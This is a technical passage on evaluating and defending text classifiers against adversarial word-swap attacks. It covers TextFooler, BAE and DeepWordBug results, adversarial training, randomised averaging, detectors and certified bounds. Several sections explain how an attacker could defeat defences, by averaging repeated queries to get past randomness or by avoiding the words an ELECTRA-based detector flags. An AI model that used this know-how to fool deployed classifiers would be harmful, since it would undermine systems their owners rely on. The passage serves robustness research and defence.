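The average accuracy under the five attacks is 35.0%, but an attacker who can run all of them doesn't face an average. The model fails on a text if any one of them works, so a combined score should take the worst result for each text. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the model is still right on text $i$ after attack $k$, and 0 otherwise. The combined accuracy under $K$ attacks is

$$A_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{k=1,\dots,K} c_{ik}.$$

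A classifier's combined accuracy, the share of texts it still labels correctly under every attack, can't be higher than its accuracy under the strongest single attack. It is often lower because different attacks succeed on different texts. BAE left the recurrent network with 25.5% accuracy and DeepWordBug left it with 23.5%. Its combined accuracy could be anywhere from zero, if no text survived both attacks, to 23.5%, if every text that survived DeepWordBug also survived BAE. The separate accuracies aren't enough to calculate it, so a tester has to keep each attack's result for each text.

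The combined attacks must all follow the same rules. Adding DeepWordBug to a test of synonym swaps changes what the test measures, because DeepWordBug introduces misspellings. Combining attacks also makes it more likely that an invalid edit will count as a success, so human readers should check a sample of the texts that enter the combined score. The query count for each text is the total across all the attacks.

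### Fresh attacks and fixed test sets

A tester who wants to compare several models can run the attack again on each one or build a single set of adversarial texts and give it to all of them. Si and colleagues tested both approaches. They ran TextFooler against one copy of BERT and one of RoBERTa, saved the resulting texts, and then retrained each model with a new random seed. These are the accuracies on the saved texts and under a fresh attack:

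| Model | SST-2, saved texts | SST-2, fresh attack | IMDB, saved texts | IMDB, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original copy | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| BERT, retrained | 45.4% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| RoBERTa, original copy | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| RoBERTa, retrained | 41.6% | 5.8% | 77.5% | 3.5% |

The fresh attack shows that retraining BERT did not make it far more robust on IMDB, although the results on the saved texts suggested that it did. TextFooler found those texts by attacking one particular copy of BERT, and many of them don't fool another copy with slightly different boundaries between classes. Models that differ more from the source model, for example in how they split text into tokens, may look even more robust on the saved texts, since Yuan and colleagues found that such differences reduce transfer.

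Si and colleagues recommend fresh attacks for this reason. Some papers didn't specify which approach they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email the researchers to find out. They call a fresh attack "targeted", which is confusing because the word elsewhere means aiming for a particular wrong class. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) uses the word as Si and colleagues do and tests its models under both approaches.

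A similar bias appears when testers select difficult texts without editing them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four test sets with each of 18 language models. For each filtering model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the texts, then removed the texts that those classifiers usually got right. Filtering with a strong model lowered every model's score. On MNLI, a three-class entailment test, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

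The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model. Models fine-tuned from the same base model as the filter did especially badly. The filter kept a disproportionate number of texts whose labels human annotators had disagreed about, so comparisons depended on the most disputable labels.

Fixed sets are still useful because they take little compute to run, everyone gets the same texts, and human readers have to check them only once, as with AdvGLUE. A developer can use them to check whether an update has brought back old errors. A fairer comparison would take texts from several source models and exclude those models, and others built on the same base, from the ranking.

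### TextAttack and its current state

TextAttack makes these choices easier to control by splitting every attack into four parts:

| Part | What it does | In TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides whether the model's output counts as a success, and scores how close a text is | Any wrong class |
| Transformation | Generates possible edits | Replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours |
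| Constraints | Reject edits that break the rules | Limits on word and sentence similarity; same part of speech; no stop words; no word changed twice |
| Search method | Chooses which edits to try and keep | Rank words by deletion, then replace them greedily |

The search uses the transformation to generate edits, the constraints to remove the bad ones, and the goal function to score the rest with the victim model. A tester can replace one part and keep the others, as Morris and colleagues did when they compared the genetic and greedy searches under the same constraints.

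The library includes ready-made versions of published attacks, called recipes, but a recipe with the same name may not match the original experiment. In the paper that introduced TextAttack, Morris and colleagues compared success rates from their recipes with the published ones:

| Attack | Model and test set | Published | TextAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% |
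| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| TextFooler | BERT, AG News | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| Particle swarm | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% | 91.8% |

Some of the gaps have known causes. The genetic attack in this comparison was a faster version with a stricter language-model filter, and the particle swarm attack used a larger synonym list than in the original paper. The victim models also came from different training runs. In the current project description, Morris and colleagues advise against comparing attack recipes without modifying them, because their constraints differ.

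Two papers could also run the same attack on the same model and get different results because they used different versions of the library. QData's *Releases*, the change log of the group that maintains TextAttack, records that version 0.2.15 fixed an error that made the average number of queries too low and another that made the transformation based on masked language models try the least probable words first. Version 0.3.7 then made the greedy searches use fewer queries under some constraints.

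TextAttack is still in use, but development has been slow. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 72 open issues and no new code since July 2024. Version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026. Its recipes now include LEAP, a newer variant of the particle-swarm attack. The developers still describe the library as "alpha" and don't name a successor.

### What a report must state

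A reader needs the following information to interpret a robustness score or repeat the test:

1. The exact victim model, its training data and the number of trained copies. For a prompted language model, this includes the prompt and the rule that turns a reply into a label.
2. The number of test texts, how the testers chose them, their average length and the clean accuracy on those same texts.
3. What the attacker could see (gradients, probabilities or only labels) and the query limit per text.
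4. The goal, transformation, constraints and search method of each attack, with every threshold, its scale and the encoder it applies to, as well as the software version.
5. Whether the testers ran a fresh attack on each model or reused saved texts, and which model those texts came from.
6. The number of texts classified correctly before the attack, after each attack and after all attacks combined, with margins of error.
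7. The average share of words changed, similarity and number of queries, and whether each average includes failed attacks.
8. The question put to human readers, the number of texts and raters, the cut-off for a pass, and the share of successful texts that passed.

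## Testing defended classifiers and proving a minimum accuracy

The best-known defence for a text classifier is adversarial training. A developer attacks the model, gives the texts that fool it their correct labels, and trains the model on them along with the original texts. The measured benefit varies between experiments and depends on how the developer tests the retrained model.

### Conflicting results on adversarial training

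TextFooler's developers attacked BERT on the MR training set, added the texts that fooled it to the training data and trained BERT again. Its accuracy on the test sentences under a new attack was 18.7%, up from 11.5% before the retraining, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. On the entailment dataset SNLI, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

Morris and colleagues tried the same thing on MR with 7,382 TextFooler examples, and separately with 825 examples from the stricter TFAdjusted. Averaged over five random seeds, neither set significantly changed how well BERT withstood the two attacks. They suggest that the earlier gain was luck. After-attack accuracy varied a lot between seeds, and even between passes through the training data, and TextFooler's developers may have trained only one model of each kind. Their 7.2-point gain is too large to be explained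 by the choice of 1,000 test sentences. But Si and colleagues trained three copies of RoBERTa with different seeds, and these differed by up to 6 points, so a difference of that size can arise without any defence.

The training procedure may matter too. Examples made once, before retraining, expose the weaknesses of the old model, and the retrained model may have others. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, instead generated new examples for each pass. They trained DistilBERT on ordinary movie-review sentences for one pass and on adversarial ones for four. The last two columns show the share of attacked sentences that the model still classified correctly:

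| Adversarial examples used in training | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Misspellings from DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| Synonym swaps from TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |

The figures appear to be calculated over only the sentences the model classified correctly before the attack, such as 49 out of 892 for the ordinary model. Over all 1,066 test sentences, training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under that attack from 4.6% to 14.3%. It also helped against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, so the model didn't just learn TextFooler's vocabulary.

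Misspellings take less computation to generate, but training on them helped less than training on TextFooler's examples, even with four times as many. When Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors, those for misspelled text clustered together, while those for TextFooler's text were more spread out. Training on misspellings therefore didn't cover many of the regions that TextFooler reaches.

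Hauser and colleagues compared several procedures on larger datasets. One used TextFooler examples generated once, and another used a different attack to generate examples throughout training. A third replaced words with random near-synonyms without running any attack. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against each resulting BERT model, followed by the training time:

| Training | AG News | Yelp |
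|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0%; 19 minutes | 90.5%; 32 minutes |
| Examples generated once | 56.2%; 45 hours | 95.1%; 57 hours |
| Examples generated throughout | 34.5%; 160 hours | 59.5%; 108 hours |
| Random near-synonyms | 52.4%; 5.5 hours | 29.8%; 9 hours |

Training on adversarial examples generated only once helped on AG News but not on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the resulting examples contain few edits, so the model learns little from them. The procedure that generated examples throughout training did best on AG News. On Yelp it did worse than random near-synonyms, but a lack of computing power had cut its training short.

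In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) trained five language models on Bangla examples from all the attacks they tested. TextFooler still succeeded on 30.9% of the texts that these models had classified correctly, and BAE on 51.7%. They used one random seed and did not publish matching results for undefended models, so these figures can't show how much the training helped.

### Random near-synonyms and averaged predictions

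The random near-synonyms are the first half of a defence that Hauser and colleagues designed for BERT. For each batch of training texts, they use gradients to find the most important words, up to 40% of each text, and leave out stop words. They replace each one with a random word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original's, and train on both versions. Because attacks tend to use distant words, the defence favours those. It chooses candidate $v_i$ for word $w$ with probability

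$$p(v_i) = \frac{1 - \cos(w, v_i)}{\sum_j \left(1 - \cos(w, v_j)\right)}.$$

If three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their probabilities are 11%, 33% and 56%.

This exposes the model to words that are otherwise rare in its training data. In the AG News training set, the typical word that TextFooler removes occurs 736 times, and the typical replacement only 18 times. The attack may therefore succeed partly because the model has had little training on the replacement words.

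The second half of the defence works when the model classifies a text. It makes eight copies, replaces a random 40% of the words in each (again leaving out stop words), adds up the model's raw class scores over the copies and picks the class with the highest total. These are the clean accuracies and TextFooler's success rates:

| Defence | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, success rate | Yelp, clean accuracy | Yelp, success rate |
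|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Near-synonyms in training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Near-synonyms and averaging | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| Averaging alone | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |

The full defence reduces clean accuracy by less than one point. Averaging without the special training reduces it much more on AG News, because an ordinary BERT model classifies text poorly when near-synonyms replace so many words.

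These results also depend on the rules of the attack. Hauser and colleagues kept TextFooler's texts from drifting by comparing every version with the original at the same similarity threshold. This lowered the attack's success rate against the undefended BERT model on AG News to 25.0%, a larger drop than retraining alone produced. Under the corrected rule, retraining lowered the rate further to 16.1%, and averaging lowered it to 3.3%.

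### Attacking the whole defended system

The 3.9% comes from a test in which Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler against the retrained model alone, then passed the finished texts through the averaging step. This resembles a transfer attack and doesn't measure an attack on the complete defence. TextFooler's texts often lie just past the boundary between two classes, so a few random swaps can move them back across it.

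A stronger test would treat the averaging as part of the victim model. The attacker would judge each candidate swap by the average score over many random copies and keep editing until the wrong class led by a safe margin. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would face the two steps together, and they leave this test to future work. They expect the defence to hold up because randomness would make it hard to find the right words to replace.

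Randomness disrupts a search like TextFooler's, but an attacker can overcome it by averaging repeated answers. If deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.05 on average, but answers to the same text vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, a ranking of words based on one query each would be mostly noise. Averaging 64 answers per word reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, which makes the effect of each deletion clear. The attack then needs 64 times as many queries, but the classifier's weakness remains. Someone who has the model's parameters can compute the same averages without querying the owner's system.

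An attack designed this way would almost certainly beat 3.9%, since it could start from TextFooler's finished texts and improve the ones that failed. The size of the improvement is unknown.

Random answers also complicate the scoring, as they do with prompted language models. An edited text that fools the system on 20% of submissions has a 49% chance of working at least once in three tries. A test should therefore submit each final text repeatedly and report how often it works, along with the number of tries a real attacker would have.

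### When a defence hides the signal

A classifier can also disrupt a search without randomness if its probabilities barely move. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that models whose confidence is far too high or far too low appear much harder to attack. Some give nearly every prediction a probability of almost 1, while others give it barely more than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. In both cases the values are so close together that an attacker can't tell which edits help.

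The softmax function divides a model's raw class scores by a temperature $T$ and turns the results into probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 4 points. At $T = 1$, its probability is 0.982. A swap that cuts the lead to 3 lowers the probability to 0.953, which an attack can detect. If training makes all the scores 20 times as large, the leads become 80 and 60, and a computer rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. If the original scores are instead divided by 1,000, the probabilities are 0.50100 and 0.50075, and a service that reports two decimals returns 0.50 for both.

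Gradient attacks have the same problem. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the correct class's raw score is $-(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is that class's probability, so it becomes zero when $p_y$ rounds to 1.

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so the model still makes the same mistakes on every text. The owner can therefore check for this effect by choosing a temperature that makes the probabilities well calibrated on ordinary texts, then running the attack again. If after-attack accuracy drops, the extra robustness was an illusion. It is safest to try several temperatures and report the lowest accuracy, or to let the attack use the difference between the raw scores.

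An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities can't undo the rounding, but can run a label-only attack or try adversarial texts made against another model. If either beats a score-based attack that is allowed the same edits and enough queries, the scores are probably misleading the search.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* also argues that adversarial training can produce extreme confidence, so some of the gains reported for it may not be real. This is another possible reason for the conflicting results, and anyone comparing a model before and after retraining should therefore rescale the confidence scores of both versions.

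### Detectors of edited text

Some systems try to detect edited texts instead of classifying them correctly. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a public language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens and runs the classifier again. If the probability of the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3, the detector flags the text.

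In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news. Masking the odd words restored the original label with 96% confidence. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of unedited texts, the detector caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples on AG News.

A 10% false-alarm rate is high for most services. If 100 out of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks, the detector will catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 ordinary texts, so only 9% of the flagged texts will be attacks. A fair score for the combined system has to count false alarms as errors, so an ordinary text is correct only if it gets the right label and no flag. An attack succeeds only if it fools the classifier and avoids the detector.

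Zhu and colleagues tested examples generated in advance by attacks that didn't account for the detector. A stronger attack would run the same check on each candidate, using one extra query, and keep editing until the classifier still gave the wrong answer after masking. Since ELECTRA is public, the attacker could also avoid words it flags. This might force the attack towards more natural edits, which would be a benefit of the defence, but a new test is needed to measure how many such edits would still work.

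### Interval bounds

After-attack accuracy is only an upper limit on accuracy over all permitted edits, but a proof can provide a lower limit. This lower limit, called certified accuracy, is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted edit changes the answer.

For a simple model, the proof is a short sum. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a weight for each word and a fixed bias of −0.3, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. In the phrase "good film", "good" has a weight of 1.2, and its two permitted synonyms have weights of 0.9 and 0.6. "Film" has a weight of 0.1, and its synonyms have weights of 0.0 and −0.2. There are nine versions of the phrase:

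| | "Film" (0.1) | First synonym (0.0) | Second synonym (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (1.2) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| First synonym (0.9) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second synonym (0.6) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

We can find the lowest of the nine totals without computing the others, by adding the lowest weight at each position. This total is $0.6 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.1$, which is still positive, so no permitted swap can change the answer. For a 20-word text with eight synonyms per word, the same method takes the minimum of nine weights at each of 20 positions, instead of computing a total for each of the $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, versions of the text.

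A neural network takes vectors instead of single weights, so interval bound propagation starts with a range for each coordinate. In the earlier example of word vectors, "good" was $(1.0, 0.2)$, "fine" was $(1.2, 0.1)$ and "solid" was $(0.7, 0.6)$. Together they span 0.7 to 1.2 on the first coordinate and 0.1 to 0.6 on the second. If the inputs to a unit with weights $w_j$ and bias $b$ lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$, its output lies between

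$$b + \sum_j \min(w_j l_j, w_j u_j) \quad \text{and} \quad b + \sum_j \max(w_j l_j, w_j u_j).$$

Many networks then apply a non-decreasing function, so the method applies it to both ends of the range to get the range for the next layer. The proof succeeds if, after the last layer, the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score.

These ranges are often much too wide. They include points such as $(0.7, 0.1)$ that don't correspond to any of the three words. The method also treats related quantities as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units both output the same number $x$, which lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method gives a range for it from −0.6 to 0.6. Such errors build up over many layers. In the linear example, a negative lowest total would mean that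 an actual adversarial example exists, but in a deep network a failed proof may mean only that the bounds are loose.

Training a network to keep its bounds narrow tends to make it less accurate. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) list a recurrent network's clean accuracy on IMDB as 89.1% after ordinary training and 77.6% after training with interval bounds.

Their own method limits how quickly the model's output can change. Let $\delta$ be the change in the input vectors. If $M_{ij}$ is the steepest possible slope of output $i$ along input $j$, and $T_{ijk}$ limits how quickly that slope can change, then

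$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

A prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than the two classes' scores can change in total. The first sum is a valid limit by itself as long as the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ stays inside the permitted region, because $M$ already covers the steepest slope anywhere in that region. Adding the second sum, which is positive, can only loosen the limit, although Bouri and colleagues present it as a way to get tighter guarantees. Penalising $T$ during training may still produce a smoother model that is harder to attack, but that is an experimental result and doesn't strengthen the proof.

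### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds require the model's parameters and become very loose for large networks. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the model. Like the averaging step in the defence by Hauser and colleagues, it classifies many randomly edited copies of a text and combines the answers, but it does so in a way that allows a proof. If $R(x)$ is a random copy of text $x$, the smoothed classifier chooses the class that wins the most votes:

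$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; P\big(\hat{y}(R(x)) = k\big).$$

Suppose each copy replaces every word with a random member of a list of ten near-synonyms. An attacker swaps "good" for "fine", and the two words' lists have eight members in common. The random replacement for "fine" then has the same distribution as the one for "good" 80% of the time, so the swap can change the vote share of any class by at most 20 percentage points. For $d$ swaps of this kind, the limit is

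$$\Delta = 1 - 0.8^d,$$

which is 36 points for two swaps and about 49 for three. With two classes, the answer is safe if the winner's vote share minus $\Delta$ is above one half.

The true vote share has to be estimated, because there are too many possible copies to classify them all. If 920 of 1,000 random copies are classified as positive, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 0.90. Two swaps leave a share of at least $0.90 - 0.36 = 0.54$, so the answer is certified. Three swaps could reduce the share to 0.41, which is less than half, so the answer is not certified for three. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the proof holds.

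The guarantee is probabilistic because the 1,000 copies may be unrepresentative. At 95% confidence, a certificate can be wrong for up to 5% of texts. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so an owner who deploys the original model to save computing costs loses the protection.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply a related method to language models. They first have a language model shorten the text to its most informative words. For each random copy they keep $s$ of the $n$ remaining words, hide the others and fill the gaps with similar words. They then group the copies by meaning and count votes only from the largest group. The proof rests on the chance that a copy hides every word the attacker changed. If the attacker changed $d$ words, the chance that at least one of them stays visible is

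$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \bigg/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

If a text has ten words and each copy keeps four, changing one word can affect 40% of the copies, so the winning class needs more than 90% of the votes. If each copy keeps only two words, changing one word affects 20% of the copies and changing two affects 38%. Hiding more words therefore allows a larger radius, but leaves the model less text to work from.

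This proof doesn't fully match the method because it assumes that the original and edited texts produce identical copies once the changed words are hidden. That holds if the filler depends only on the visible words, but Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, so changing a hidden word can still change the copy. They also multiply $\Delta$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how stable the filling step is. A factor below 1 makes the certified radius larger, so the factor must be valid for every permitted edit, not just typical ones.

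The shortening step weakens the guarantee further. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but one edit to the full text could affect which words the language model keeps and so cause several of those changes.

### Published certificates and after-attack accuracy

For GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues report an average certified radius of 1.58 words on the movie-review set SST-2 and 3.51 words on AG News. An earlier method that only hides words reached 1.24 and 2.78. Wang and colleagues plot certified accuracy as curves without listing the values, but the average radius limits how high it can be. If texts without a certificate count as zero, at most $1.58/2 = 79\%$ of the SST-2 texts can have a radius of two or more, and at most 53% three or more.

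In *S-GBT*, Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, but they use the term for the share of texts on which a particle-swarm attack failed. A different attack might succeed on many of those texts. The figure can exceed the model's clean accuracy of 63.3% because it covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying the two gives an after-attack accuracy of 57.4%.

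The next table puts the published guarantees beside after-attack accuracies calculated in this way from the reported clean accuracies and attack results. The attacks on CluCERT used Vicuna, a different language model from the one in the certificates:

| Defence and test set | Published guarantee | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CluCERT, SST-2 | Average radius of 1.58 words | 91.0% | 53.4% (TextBugger), 62.6% (DeepWordBug) |
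| CluCERT, AG News | Average radius of 3.51 words | 84.3% | 59.2% (TextBugger), 61.6% (DeepWordBug) |
| S-GBT, Yahoo! Answers | No proved accuracy | 63.3% | 57.4% (particle swarm) |
| S-GBT, IMDB | No proved accuracy | 79.4% | 63.8% (PWWS), 73.3% (particle swarm) |

The S-GBT rows are for a convolutional network. On IMDB, which of two methods does better under the PWWS attack depends on the denominator. S-GBT kept 80.3% of its originally correct answers, compared with 76.3% for an older method by two of the same researchers. But the older method had a higher clean accuracy, 90.2%, so it classified 68.8% of all texts correctly under attack, compared with 63.8% for S-GBT.

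A proof and an attack are most informative when they cover the same model, texts and permitted edits. If certified accuracy is 40% and after-attack accuracy is 65%, the worst-case accuracy lies between them. A stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow this range. If the attack fools the model on a text with an interval-bound certificate, using only permitted swaps, there is also a mistake in the proof or the program. With randomised smoothing, a few such cases can occur by chance.

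### Edits outside the proof

A proof over synonym lists protects only against the words on those lists. In the "good film" example, adding a third synonym for "good" with a weight of 0.4 would lower the minimum total to −0.1, and the guarantee would disappear although the model hadn't changed. An attacker can use that synonym whether or not the tester listed it. Bouri and colleagues let a word be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours among GloVe embeddings that lie within a fixed distance. PWWS takes its words from WordNet and the particle swarm attack takes them from HowNet, so even a complete proof over the GloVe lists might not cover the attacks in Bouri and colleagues' own experiments. Their method also assumes that the number of words stays the same, which leaves out insertions, deletions and most paraphrases.

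Longer lists aren't always better. GloVe hasn't been counter-fitted, so opposites such as "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. If both are on the same list, the proof succeeds only when the model gives the same answer for either word, which a sentiment classifier should not do.

A certificate that allows any replacement for a limited number of words covers replacements that change the meaning, whatever the text. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" differ by one word, so a classifier that labels the first sentence positive with a certified radius of one must also label the second positive. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller radius on SST-2 partly to sentences that rely on a few emotional words. A small radius may be correct for such sentences, because replacing one of those words can change the sentiment.
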